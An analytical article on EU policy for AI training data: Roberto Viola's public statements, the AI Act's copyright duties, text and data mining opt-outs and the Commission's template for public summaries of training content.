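# Roberto Viola on AI training data, copyright and the public summary of training content

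## Viola's role, the two copyright duties and his public position

Roberto Viola is an Italian civil servant who has led DG CONNECT (the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology), the European Commission's department for digital policy, since 2015. DG CONNECT contains the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. DG CONNECT also contains the Commission's copyright unit, as the title page of the European Commission's *Study on copyright and new technologies* (2022) shows.

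Developers train general-purpose models on very large collections of text, images, sound and video, much of it under copyright. An exception in EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital content to find patterns, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The AI Act adds two duties for the companies that develop the models. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Authors, publishers and producers complain that these rules give them too little protection, while AI developers complain that the rules are a burden. Viola's department is directly involved in the dispute because its AI Office supplies the form for the summary and checks whether companies comply.

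Viola is an engineer by training. Before he moved to Brussels, he was secretary general of AGCOM, Italy's media and telecoms regulator, according to Armangau's Euronews interview, *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*. He was still director-general on 1 October 2026, when *Tlc*, an item from the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, quoted him in that role.

A director-general is the most senior official of a department. Viola's staff draft proposals, run consultations and apply the rules in force, and he works under a commissioner, who since December 2024 has been Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. New legislation needs a proposal from the Commission as a whole and the agreement of the European Parliament and of the member states' governments in the Council, so Viola cannot make law himself. Creators' groups therefore lobby commissioners. In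 December 2024, 13 organisations of writers, performers, composers and other artists wrote to Virkkunen and to Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for culture. The introduction to *Joint letter on AI to European Commission's Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2024), published by the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA), describes the two commissioners as in charge of policy on generative AI and copyright in the cultural sectors.

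Virkkunen is also the one who presents such policy in public. Cuomo (2026), in *Più trasparenza per fornitori sistemi IA*, quoted her on new Commission guidelines about transparency under the AI Act. Viola's own remarks are evidence of how the head of the responsible department sees his task, but they do not commit the Commission.

### The two duties and who enforces them

Article 53(1) of the AI Act lists the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies or bodies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. Two of these duties concern copyright.

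Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights. In particular, the provider must identify and respect the opt-outs that rightsholders have made under Article 4(3) of the 2019 Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

Point (d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, using a template that the AI Office provides.

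Point (c) covers conduct, such as what a company's web crawler does when it reaches a site whose owner has opted out, and point (d) covers disclosure. A provider can breach either duty while meeting the other. It could ignore opt-outs and still publish a complete summary, or respect every opt-out and publish nothing.

The Commission published an instrument for each duty in July 2025. The Code of Practice, which has a chapter on copyright, came out on 10 July and the template on 24 July. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* gives these dates and records that both instruments took effect on 2 August 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must still fulfil both duties.

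The AI Office enforces the duties. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), which answers a resolution that Parliament adopted on 10 March 2026, states that the Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models, whether or not they have signed the Code, and assesses whether their summaries conform to the template. It also says the two duties "should support compliance with EU copyright law". This modest claim fits the Office's limited mandate. Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the Office checks whether a provider has fulfilled the duties but does not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

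Courts decide whether a provider has infringed copyright. If a newspaper has opted out and later finds a model reproducing its articles, the AI Office can examine whether the provider had a policy capable of recognising the opt-out and whether its summary was adequate, but it cannot award damages. To get damages, the newspaper must sue in a national court and show that the provider copied its work and that no exception covered the copying. The public summary may help the newspaper decide whether to sue. In its answer to Parliament, the Commission also points to remedies outside the AI Act, including Article 8 of the directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which lets courts order the disclosure of certain information in infringement cases.

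The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the mining exception means. In its answer, the European Commission referred to C-250/25, a case then pending before the Court, and left the interpretation of Article 4 to the judges. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, accepts in its opinion (ECS 2025) that the directive's mining exceptions can cover some of the operations involved in training a generative model, but "certainly not all aspects or stages" in the life of a model. If the Court agrees, a provider could respect every opt-out and still infringe copyright at a stage the exception does not cover. A ruling would also affect the AI Office, because point (c) requires a policy to comply with copyright law as a whole, so a change in how that law is interpreted changes what an adequate policy has to contain.

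### Existing rules before new ones

Viola made his most direct statement on AI legislation in the September 2024 Euronews interview. "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed," he told Armangau. He considered the AI Act very comprehensive and said it now had to be applied. Together with the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act, he said, it formed Europe's "enabling rules". He thought the priority "for the time being" should be to enforce existing rules.

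His list omits the Copyright Directive, and the interview contains no question about copyright. At the time of the interview, the AI Act had been in force for only a few weeks, its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for almost another year, and the AI Office was still in what Viola called its first wave of recruitment. Neither the Code of Practice nor the template existed. Virkkunen had not yet taken office, so Viola was not describing the policy of the commissioner he now works under.

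He had called for the adoption of the AI Act a year earlier. On 30 October 2023 he gave the keynote speech, scheduled for twenty minutes (AGCOM, 2023), at the international day of Eurovisioni, a film and television festival in Rome. The organisers' account, CICT-ICFT's *Summary of the 36th edition of the International Festival of Cinema* (2023), reports that he stressed the importance of adopting the regulation and named 8 December as the deadline for the negotiations. It reports no remarks by him on copyright. Parliament, Council and Commission were still negotiating the text, so his support for adopting it does not show what he thought of the copyright duties it would eventually contain.

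For copyright, Viola's 2024 position probably means that he would want the AI Office to apply Article 53 and see how it works before anyone drafts a further law. That would disappoint rightsholders who consider the present rules inadequate. It would also give little comfort to developers who want lighter duties, since he was asking for enforcement. He also said that regulation should be "straightforward yet effective in safeguarding citizens", and each side could cite the half of that phrase it prefers.

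However, this inference is weaker than it looks. Viola was speaking of AI regulation, and a rule making AI companies pay for licences could instead be an amendment to copyright law. It is unclear whether he would count that as the additional regulation he thought unnecessary. He also limited his view to the time being. On 29 September 2026 the Commission opened a consultation whose subjects include the use of protected content in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). In the notice on its website, *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, the Commission asks for views on options for possible future measures. Viola made his remark in September 2024, so it cannot settle what he thinks of those options.

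### Journalism and investment

A year after the interview, Viola's emphasis was different. On 2 October 2025, ten weeks after the Commission published the template, he spoke at Connact Media, an event in the European Parliament on the future of news and the cultural industries. The account in Eunews' *Media and AI, Viola (DG Connect)* (2025) is a rough English translation (at one point it calls him "the CEO"), so his exact words deserve some caution, but his general argument is fairly clear. He told the audience that rules are not enough and that public and private investors have to act together.

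To support this, he admitted that during the first wave of the web "we largely underestimated the destructive effect on the value chain of professional journalism". He said the next challenge would come from a web of AI agents, and that Europe should not repeat the mistake. Eunews also mentions studies in which almost one in ten people searching for information online stop at the AI summary. Publishers that depend on visits to their sites lose these readers.

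This is the closest Viola comes in any reported statement to rightsholders' complaint, and press publishers could fairly cite it. But his remedy differs from theirs. Publishers and authors want AI companies to ask permission and to pay. Eunews reports that Viola wanted Europe to "play the game and not just be the referee" by training European AI models, investing in large computing centres and giving media investment a prominent place in the next long-term EU budget. Public money might keep a newsroom open, but it would not oblige AI companies to pay for a licence or settle who may train AI on the newsroom's archive.

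His programme may even worsen the conflict. European developers need training data as much as American ones do, and each opt-out reduces what they can use without a licence. His department has a reason to keep data accessible because it wants European models to succeed, but it also supervises Article 53, which gives it a reason to insist that developers respect opt-outs. This tension is an inference from his two aims. Viola did not discuss it, and the report of his speech does not mention copyright.

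### Diverging national laws

At the same event, Viola said that Europe had to move forward with implementing the AI Act in the short term. He then said of the member states, "We are very concerned about national runaways from one side or the other." "Runaways" probably stands for an Italian idiom about rushing ahead alone. He added that the Commission would be "very calm in examining the national laws".

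Viola is not reported as naming any law, but his Italian listeners had a recent example in their own country. Nine days earlier, Italy had adopted Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025, which added an article on AI and text mining to the Italian copyright statute. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, quotes the new Article 70-septies, which permits copying for text and data mining by AI systems, including generative ones, if the user has lawful access to the material and the copying complies with two existing articles of the statute. Euroconsumers concludes that the new article creates no exception and only clarifies that AI training must fit the existing ones. On that reading, Italy hardly rushed ahead, and nothing in the speech suggests that Viola meant this law.

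The Commission has raised this worry before. At the 2023 Eurovisioni meeting, participants discussed Italian and French draft rules on how prominently television sets must display traditional channels. The Commission had rejected both drafts because they did not ensure coordination with authorities in other member states, and Viola expected the disagreement to end within weeks, according to CICT-ICFT.

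Applied to copyright, his concern suggests that he would prefer a common European understanding of what counts as a valid opt-out and what a provider must do about it. A developer that trains one model for the whole EU would have good reason to want the same. An EU-wide rule could accept almost any clear reservation, or only those in a few technical formats, and either version would prevent the divergence that worried him. Uniformity is harder to achieve for copyright than for the AI Act, because the Act applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive has to be implemented through national laws, which leads to some variation.

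### Nothing on the template or the opt-out

No public statement by Viola on the template or the opt-out has been found in English or Italian. The most likely occasion for one was the 2025 Eurovisioni conference in Rome, on 21 November. The programme in Radio Radicale's *Eurovisioni XXXVIII* lists his opening speech at 10:00 and a session on audiovisual production and copyright in the face of AI at 10:45. That session was to cover the effects of the AI Act on copyright protection and the remuneration of authors, producers and publishers, and its speakers included the chief legal officer of SIAE, the Italian collecting society. Radio Radicale recorded the day, but no transcript or press report of Viola's speech has been found, and the programme alone does not show whether he addressed copyright.

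Viola was also due to speak at a private meeting on 8 December 2025, where members of national parliaments and the European Parliament were to discuss the AI Act. The draft programme in Senato della Repubblica's *Riunione interparlamentare “Democrazia, innovazione e legge sull'intelligenza artificiale”* (2025) lists him as presenting the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's strategy for building up European AI. Copyright could well have come up, because access to high-quality data is one of the plan's five areas. But the meeting was to follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it.

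His later appearances in the Italian media are about other subjects. The published summary of *Il futuro tech dell'Europa*, a June 2026 interview on Sky TG24, mentions chips, quantum technology, biotechnology and energy. On 1 October 2026, two days after the copyright consultation opened, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor quoted him on fibre networks.

Other officials have said more in public than Viola. Giuseppe Abbamonte, then head of media policy at the Commission, spoke in 2024 of "endless" talks with rightsholders about whether the copyright rules work in practice for generative AI, according to LexisNexis' *EU copyright and generative AI* (2024). The Commission also went well beyond Viola's public statements in its answer to Parliament, where it promised to explore changes to copyright law and new measures to help rightsholders conclude licences. Viola's department, which houses the copyright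 unit, very probably helped draft that answer, but it is the Commission's text, and there is no record of whether he argued for or against those passages.

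## The opt-out from text and data mining

To train a model, a developer has to copy content, usually by putting it into a dataset, formatting it and processing it during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). EU law gives rightsholders the exclusive right to authorise even temporary or partial copies, so the developer needs permission or an exception. Commercial developers rely on the exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive.

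Article 4 covers only works the developer can lawfully access, such as pages on the open web or a database it subscribes to. The developer may copy these works for text and data mining without asking or paying, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Paragraph 3 lets the rightsholder stop this by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. After a valid reservation, the exception no longer applies to the work, and the developer needs a licence, which the rightsholder can refuse or charge for.

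A rightsholder who does nothing leaves the work open to mining. This is why much of the dispute concerns technical details, such as which file a crawler has to read. If an opt-out fails for a technical reason, the developer can keep copying the work and owes the rightsholder nothing.

Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research. Only research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, can use it, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. A university may therefore mine a newspaper archive it subscribes to even if the newspaper has reserved its rights. If an AI company later copies the university's dataset to train a commercial model, the company has to rely on Article 4 instead, and the newspaper's reservation applies.

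### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act does not list the signals that providers must read to find rights reservations. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice is more specific, but it applies only to providers that sign it.

Signatories commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages not to visit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published the robots.txt protocol in September 2022, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

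Signatories also commit to following certain other machine-readable signals, such as metadata attached to a file. According to Boniface de Champris (2026) in *Copyright & AI*, a signal qualifies if a standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted and "generally agreed" in inclusive discussions at EU level. The requirement of general agreement gives AI developers considerable leverage, because it is hard to call a signal generally agreed while the companies that would have to read it object.

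In the rest of the chapter, signatories undertake not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers, to keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers, and to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works. They also name a contact point where rightsholders can complain electronically and expect a diligent reply within a reasonable time. The chapter does not set up an arbitrator or a right to payment.

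The preamble adds that signing the Code does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

Rightsholders objected to the chapter while independent experts were drafting it. In March 2025 a coalition of organisations from across the cultural sectors rejected the third draft in a joint statement, saying its requirements were too weak to help them exercise or enforce their rights. The third draft asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier of a ready-made dataset had obeyed robots.txt when collecting it. The final Code dropped that commitment, and its rules on reservations concern crawling by signatories or on their behalf.

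### Copies on other sites

A newspaper can block every AI crawler in its robots.txt file, but that file covers only the newspaper's own web addresses. Its articles may also appear on a partner site that republishes them under licence, or in a forum where readers have pasted them. If the partner's robots.txt file doesn't block AI crawlers, a crawler can copy the articles from there, and its operator will still have kept the Code's commitment on robots.txt.

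It is less clear whether the operator has complied with Article 4. Paragraph 3 refers to rightsholders reserving the use of works and does not mention websites. On one reading, the newspaper has reserved its articles wherever they appear, so the developer needed a licence for the copies too. On another reading, a reservation is "appropriate" only if a crawler can find it where the copy is. The first reading fits the wording better, but it would make developers responsible for reservations they have no practical way to discover.

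### Reservations in ordinary prose

Many sites have no AI instructions in robots.txt but state in their terms of use that nobody may mine their content. A person can understand this statement, but a crawler that checks only robots.txt will miss it. Recital 18 of the directive supports these sites' position, because it lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means of reserving rights.

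According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, said in November 2026 that a reservation in terms of use can suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand it. A sentence that no crawler could interpret in 2020 might therefore be a valid reservation today. A company that sells a model capable of summarising contracts would have trouble arguing that it cannot read a website's terms. It could still object to the cost, because running a language model over the terms of millions of sites is much more expensive than checking one small file on each.

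### Models trained outside the EU

In early 2026 a group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether music generators such as Suno and Udio could still be offered to people in the EU, given that all the French collecting societies for musical authors and performers had opted out on behalf of their members. Virkkunen answered for the Commission on 20 February. AEPO-ARTIS's *Commission states that GPAI models trained without respecting rights reservations* quotes her as saying that after a valid reservation by a collecting society, mining "would henceforth require prior authorisation from the concerned rightsholders". She added that the obligation applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place.

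AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, concluded that models trained without respecting rights reservations cannot be deployed in the EU. This goes further than the words it quotes. Virkkunen's second remark closely follows Recital 106 of the AI Act, on the duty to have a copyright policy. The AI Office can therefore ask an American provider how it treats European opt-outs. But copyright is territorial, and a French musician who sues over copies made on a server in California will normally have to argue under American law, where the opt-out in Article 4 has no force. The duty to have a copyright policy also applies only to general-purpose models, and it is not clear that a model that only makes music qualifies.

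### Whether the exception covers generative AI

These cases matter only if training a generative model counts as text and data mining. If it does not, Article 4 never allowed the copying, developers have needed licences all along, and rightsholders do not need to opt out.

The directive's definition of mining covers any automated technique that generates information, such as patterns, from digital text and data. Developers can argue that training fits this definition because it adjusts a model's parameters to match statistical patterns in enormous numbers of texts. Their opponents answer that training has a different purpose. A researcher who mines medical papers for links between drugs and side effects wants facts from them. A generative model also picks up how authors express themselves, and its output can then compete with their work.

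Axel Voss, the German conservative who steered the Copyright Directive through Parliament and was rapporteur for Parliament's resolution of March 2026, has argued that the legislators of 2019 did not write the text and data mining exception for generative AI. Nicola Lucchi's *Generative AI and Copyright*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee published in July 2025, also found a mismatch between the mining exceptions and how developers train models.

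Voss knows the history of the text better than most, but courts interpret the text as adopted, and a broad definition can cover techniques nobody had in mind. The later AI Act also weakens his argument, because its duty to respect opt-outs would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training at all. Virkkunen also assumes in her answer that Article 4 applies to training, because she treats prior authorisation as the consequence of an opt-out.

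### Like Company v Google

The question reached the Court of Justice through a dispute between Google and Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites. In July 2023, one of the sites reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article. Gemini's answer included the dimensions of a special pool and critics' worries, none of which were in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company sued, alleging that Google had used its articles to train Gemini's models and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers.

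On 3 April 2025 a Budapest court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. Two of the Budapest court's four questions concerned AI training. The European Copyright Society urged the EU judges to be cautious, partly because it found the facts in the reference unclear.

Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible as hypothetical, since there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Like Company also relied only on the press publishers' right, a separate right created by the Copyright Directive that protects publishers against online uses of their publications. In Szpunar's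 view, training is not an online use.

Szpunar still discussed training, and largely sided with the developers. He accepted that training involves acts of reproduction, but concluded that the mining exception generally permits them. He based this on the wording, context and purpose of Article 4, then checked the result against the three-step test (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Under that test, which EU law takes from international copyright treaties, an exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. Opponents can use the second and third conditions to argue that an exception is too broad if it allows developers to train systems on authors' works that then compete with those authors. Szpunar concluded that the test did not require a narrower reading.

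Viola said that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or bypass technical protection, and that they must respect opt-outs. Cornelißen reports that Viola recognised robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, along with Google-Extended, a name that site operators can put in the file to refuse Google's use of their content for AI. In response to the objection that rightsholders cannot tell whether anyone respects their opt-outs, Viola pointed to the public summary.

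This is the most detailed answer so far to Voss and the parliamentary study, but an advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the judges follow his main advice, they will not rule on training at all. The opinion would then be influential, but a court in Munich or Paris could still reject it. By early December 2026 the Court had not given judgment.

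The judges are more likely to decide when a chatbot's answers infringe copyright. Szpunar thought that Gemini may freely report the facts in an article, but that an answer can infringe if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. Bypassing a paywall to retrieve an article can also infringe. According to Rijo, he rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly consent to such use. He doubted, however, that the dolphin summary met the test for infringement.

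Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects to the opinion's economics. He counts 34 premises about markets in it, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with the companies that use their articles, which no competition authority has found to be true. If he is right, the opt-out is worth less than it appears, because a small site that refuses training keeps its articles out of the next model but may never get an offer for them.

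### Which signals developers should have to read

Even if Szpunar's reading prevails, someone has to decide which signals count besides robots.txt. In early 2026 the Commission asked for views on this to help it draw up a list of generally agreed signals. It planned two workshops, but participants disagreed so widely at the first, in June, that the Commission postponed the second.

In September 2026, De Champris gave the developers' case against a long list of opt-out methods on a blog of the technology trade association CCIA. He considered none of the seven candidates under discussion fit for purpose, and singled out two that he said were receiving particular attention from the Commission. One, the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), lets a site declare in machine-readable form that it reserves its rights. French publishers developed it in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium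 (W3C), but the W3C has not adopted it as a standard. The other, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), attaches statements about permitted uses to individual files such as images and recordings.

De Champris argues that making such signals compulsory would fragment the web, raise compliance costs and weaken European AI. Metadata in a file can be altered, often gets lost when people copy the file, and does not reliably show who owns the work. He wants the IETF to improve the existing protocols instead. He also complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of the workshops, so too few AI developers were represented. That criticism is fair, because the Code requires the process to be inclusive. His argument about cost is harder to assess, because he speaks for companies that would have to pay for each additional signal.

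Rightsholders reply that robots.txt alone is not enough. Whoever runs a website controls the file, and songwriters, actors and photographers usually do not run the sites where their work appears. The file also works by web address, so it cannot protect a song that has spread across thousands of pages. A signal embedded in the recording would travel with it.

That would not solve everything either. AEPO-ARTIS points out that once a producer has put a performance into a recording, the performer has no control over the metadata attached to it. It therefore wants the Commission to make sure that the producers and distributors who control the files respect reservations made collectively, such as those of the French societies. De Champris, by contrast, uses the unreliability of metadata as a reason not to require it.

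The developers' preferred route has since moved forward. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared signal in robots.txt, and an engineer at Anthropic submitted the specification to the IETF. Until now a site has had to name each company's crawler separately. With Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, it adds one group of instructions for AI training, which can allow or refuse training on particular parts of the site. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says the company will also keep obeying its existing controls.

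No company had begun to read the signal when Rijo compared the announcements. Microsoft set a date of 1 February 2027, Google aimed for early 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date. Kelley's text is an individual draft that expires in May 2027, so it does not yet count as an adopted standard under the Code. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers would depend on companies choosing to honour the signal. Companies have less choice in the EU than elsewhere, because the AI Act obliges providers to identify reservations with state-of-the-art technology. Once several of the largest developers can read the signal, competitors will find it hard to claim that they are unable to do so.

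The change also creates new ways for an opt-out to fail. *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under the draft, a general instruction telling all crawlers to stay away does not count as an objection to training. Microsoft will stop recognising its older opt-out tags on 1 March 2027, so a site that relies on them and misses the announcement will lose its protection with Microsoft. A court might still hold that the old tag was an express reservation under Article 4, but the owner would have to sue to find out.

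## The template for summaries of training content

A publisher that has opted out still has to find out whether developers respected its choice. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the publisher depends largely on the public summary that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires. This summary must be "sufficiently detailed". The Act does not define the phrase, but recital 107 in its preamble gives some guidance.

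Under recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections and describing other sources in narrative form. It should also take due account of trade secrets.

These aims conflict. A novelist considering suing an AI company wants to know whether it trained on a particular book. A summary can be comprehensive, covering every kind of source, without naming any book. Naming books would help the novelist but would also show competitors what the company had collected. Recital 107 does not rank these aims and leaves the template to the AI Office, so Viola's department had to decide how much developers must reveal.

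### From the consultation to the final text

The AI Office consulted the public from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received over 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In slides for a meeting on 17 January 2025, the European AI Office (2025) reported that rightsholders and civil society groups wanted developers to disclose all their sources work by work, while providers opposed naming individual works or web addresses and did not want to reveal the exact proportions of their data. The Office described its own approach as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

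Both camps had already drafted their own templates. A blueprint by Open Future (2024), a European digital-policy think tank, asked for the total size of the training data and a list of every dataset. The trade association CCIA published a much less demanding one three days before the Office's meeting. CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025) proposed that companies disclose types of data, such as podcasts or books, and main sources, such as "the scraping of public websites". Its first principle was that transparency must not compromise trade secrets or the safety of models. Some developers were less protective of trade secrets. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, argued in *EU Training Data Transparency* that such secrets deserve due consideration but not absolute deference.

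The AI Office then took written comments, and the final text reflects input from 111 stakeholders. The table compares the January outline with the template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025.

| Item | Outline, January 2025 | Template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | A figure for each type of content and each category of source | One of three broad ranges for each type of content, across all sources |
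| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% of the data in this category | Those above 3% of the public data for any one type of content |
| Private datasets without a rightsholder's licence | Name those above 5% of the category | Name the main ones, but only if publicly known |
| Scraped domains to name | Top 10% for each type of content | Top 10% overall, representative of the types of content |
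| Shorter domain list for small firms | Not for models with systemic risk | No exception for such models |
| Opted-out content | Measures during and after collection | Measures before and during collection |

Some of these changes favoured transparency. In *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), written with the Mozilla Foundation, the think tank Open Future warned that a company could escape the 5% threshold by splitting a dataset. It could, for instance, divide Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, by language. Open Future also warned that a single threshold would favour video and images, whose files are larger than text files. The final template forbids splitting and measures each type of content separately. However, the Commission did not require a list of all datasets, which was Open Future's main request.

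Other changes favoured developers, who no longer have to report how much data came from each category of source. The change for small firms could also matter, because a start-up with few employees may raise enough money to train a very powerful model.

The Office had planned to finish the template between April and June. CCIA Europe (2025) complained in June that the template, the Code and the guidelines were still missing, and asked for a postponement. The complaint was reasonable because a company launching a model on 2 August 2025 had nine days to complete the template.

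### What a provider has to fill in

In the first part of the form, the provider gives general information, including its name, the model's name, the latest date of data collection and the languages covered. For the amount of training text, the provider ticks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. One model in the middle range could have 10,000 times as much training text as another. If a company modifies another provider's model enough to become a provider itself, it reports only the data it added and identifies the original model.

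The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and includes material not protected by copyright. It does not have to cover articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them. This is a serious gap for news publishers. In Like Company v Google, Szpunar treated such retrieval as an online use of a press publication, so a publisher could have a claim over a use that does not have to appear in any summary.

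The second part lists sources. The provider must name and link to each public dataset that is "large" under the 3% threshold. If a company trains on public datasets containing 10 trillion tokens of text, it must name every dataset with more than 300 billion. A collection of 200,000 novels with 150,000 tokens each would contain 30 billion, so the company could describe it in general terms without naming it.

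For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider says only that it has such licences and what type of content they cover. The European Commission's justification is that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. This makes sense for a newspaper that has signed a contract with an AI company, but is less convincing for an author whose publisher made the deal and who may never have seen the contract. Other private datasets need only a general description unless they are publicly known.

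For scraped data, the provider must name its crawlers and explain how they treat paywalls and robots.txt. It must also state the collection period, describe the types of sites visited and list the most relevant domains.

In the section on user data, the provider states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, such as email or social media. If it used data from those services, it must describe them in general terms. A user can learn from the summary that an email service supplied training data, but not whether the company used a particular message.

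Synthetic data is content that one AI model generates to train another. The provider must name the generating model if it is on the market. If it is not, the provider must describe it, including its training data where known and relevant to people's rights. Without this rule, a company could train an unreleased model on copyrighted books, use its output to train a public model and never mention the books. A final category covers everything else, including printed works the provider has scanned.

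In the third part, on data processing, providers describe how they avoid or remove illegal content, which includes unauthorised uses of copyrighted material. They also state whether they have signed the Code of Practice and which opt-out signals they, or the suppliers of their datasets, have honoured. The opt-out signals may be the most practical information for a rightsholder. For example, a publisher that relies on the TDM Reservation Protocol but finds only robots.txt in the summary should probably change its robots.txt file too.

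### A provider that scraped one million domains

Suppose a large company scraped one million domains and used content from all of them for training. It would have to name the top 10% by amount of content, which is 100,000 domains, but could leave the other 900,000 unnamed.

A small or medium-sized company that scraped the same domains must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Five percent would be 50,000, so it has to name only 1,000. The percentage matters only to companies of this size that scraped fewer than 20,000 domains. One that scraped 10,000 would have to name 500. A footnote in the Commission's notice omits the words "whichever is lower", but the form and the Commission's FAQ include them.

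These lists cover a larger share of the scraped content than of the domains, because large sites supply much of the text on the web. For illustration, if the amount scraped from each domain were inversely proportional to its rank, the tenth-largest domain would supply a tenth as much as the largest. The 100,000 domains would then supply about 84% of the scraped content, and the small company's 1,000 domains about 52%. Such a list could give researchers a fair picture of what a model was trained on, but it would leave out most small publishers.

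The owner of a local news site that ranks 400,000th can learn from a properly completed summary which crawlers the company used, when they collected data, what types of site they visited and which opt-out signals they followed. The owner can then search the site's server logs for those crawlers. A match would show that a crawler had visited, but not that the company had trained on the articles. The site's absence from the list would not prove that it hadn't been scraped, because the list leaves out nine out of ten scraped domains.

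A rightsholder can also ask a provider whether it scraped a domain and trained on protected content from it. The European Commission recommends that providers answer, but this is voluntary, so a provider can refuse and still comply with the template.

Even the owners of listed sites learn little about individual works. The form asks for domain names such as "example.com", so a writer on a blogging platform may find only the platform's name. The list also covers only sites scraped by the provider or on its behalf. If the company got the local site's articles through Common Crawl, it reports Common Crawl as a public dataset and does not have to list the site, whatever its rank.

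### Objections from rightsholders and developers

On 30 July 2025, six days after the template's publication, a coalition of organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it, along with the Code and the Commission's guidelines. In News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they called the outcome "a missed opportunity", said the template would not provide sufficient transparency "about the majority of copyright works" used in training, and asked the Commission to revisit the package.

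The template supports their main complaint, because a provider can complete it without identifying a single work. *The EU’s AI training data template*, an opinion article in Scottish Legal News, points out that rightsholders must still prove that their works were used, a difficulty that Like Company faced in its case against Google.

But the coalition went too far in saying the package was "to the sole benefit" of AI providers. Rightsholders gained a list of domains and the names of crawlers, neither of which CCIA mentioned when it announced its own template.

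The European Commission argues that details of specific works would go beyond a "summary". This reading of the law is convincing, since recital 107 gives the main data collections as an example of what to list. The argument is weaker for domains, because a list of one million domain names would be long but hardly technical, and a company could publish it as a downloadable file, as it may already do with the shorter list. The 10% threshold is a policy choice. The Commission says it balanced transparency against trade secrets but does not explain why it chose 10%.

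The European Commission's FAQ also overstates what rightsholders will learn from the form. It says they will receive "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", but a provider can cover all its licensed data by ticking boxes. It also says they will be better able to assess whether developers met the conditions for lawful mining, although they will have to rely largely on each developer's own account of how it treated opt-outs.

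Most of the developers' objections predate the final template. In May 2025, EuroISPA, an association of internet service providers, and other industry groups issued a joint statement asking for an "innovation-friendly" approach (EuroISPA, 2025). *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission from early 2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that detailed information about datasets would endanger trade secrets and model security. It also said that some of the information was technically infeasible to provide, such as when developers had collected data for earlier models.

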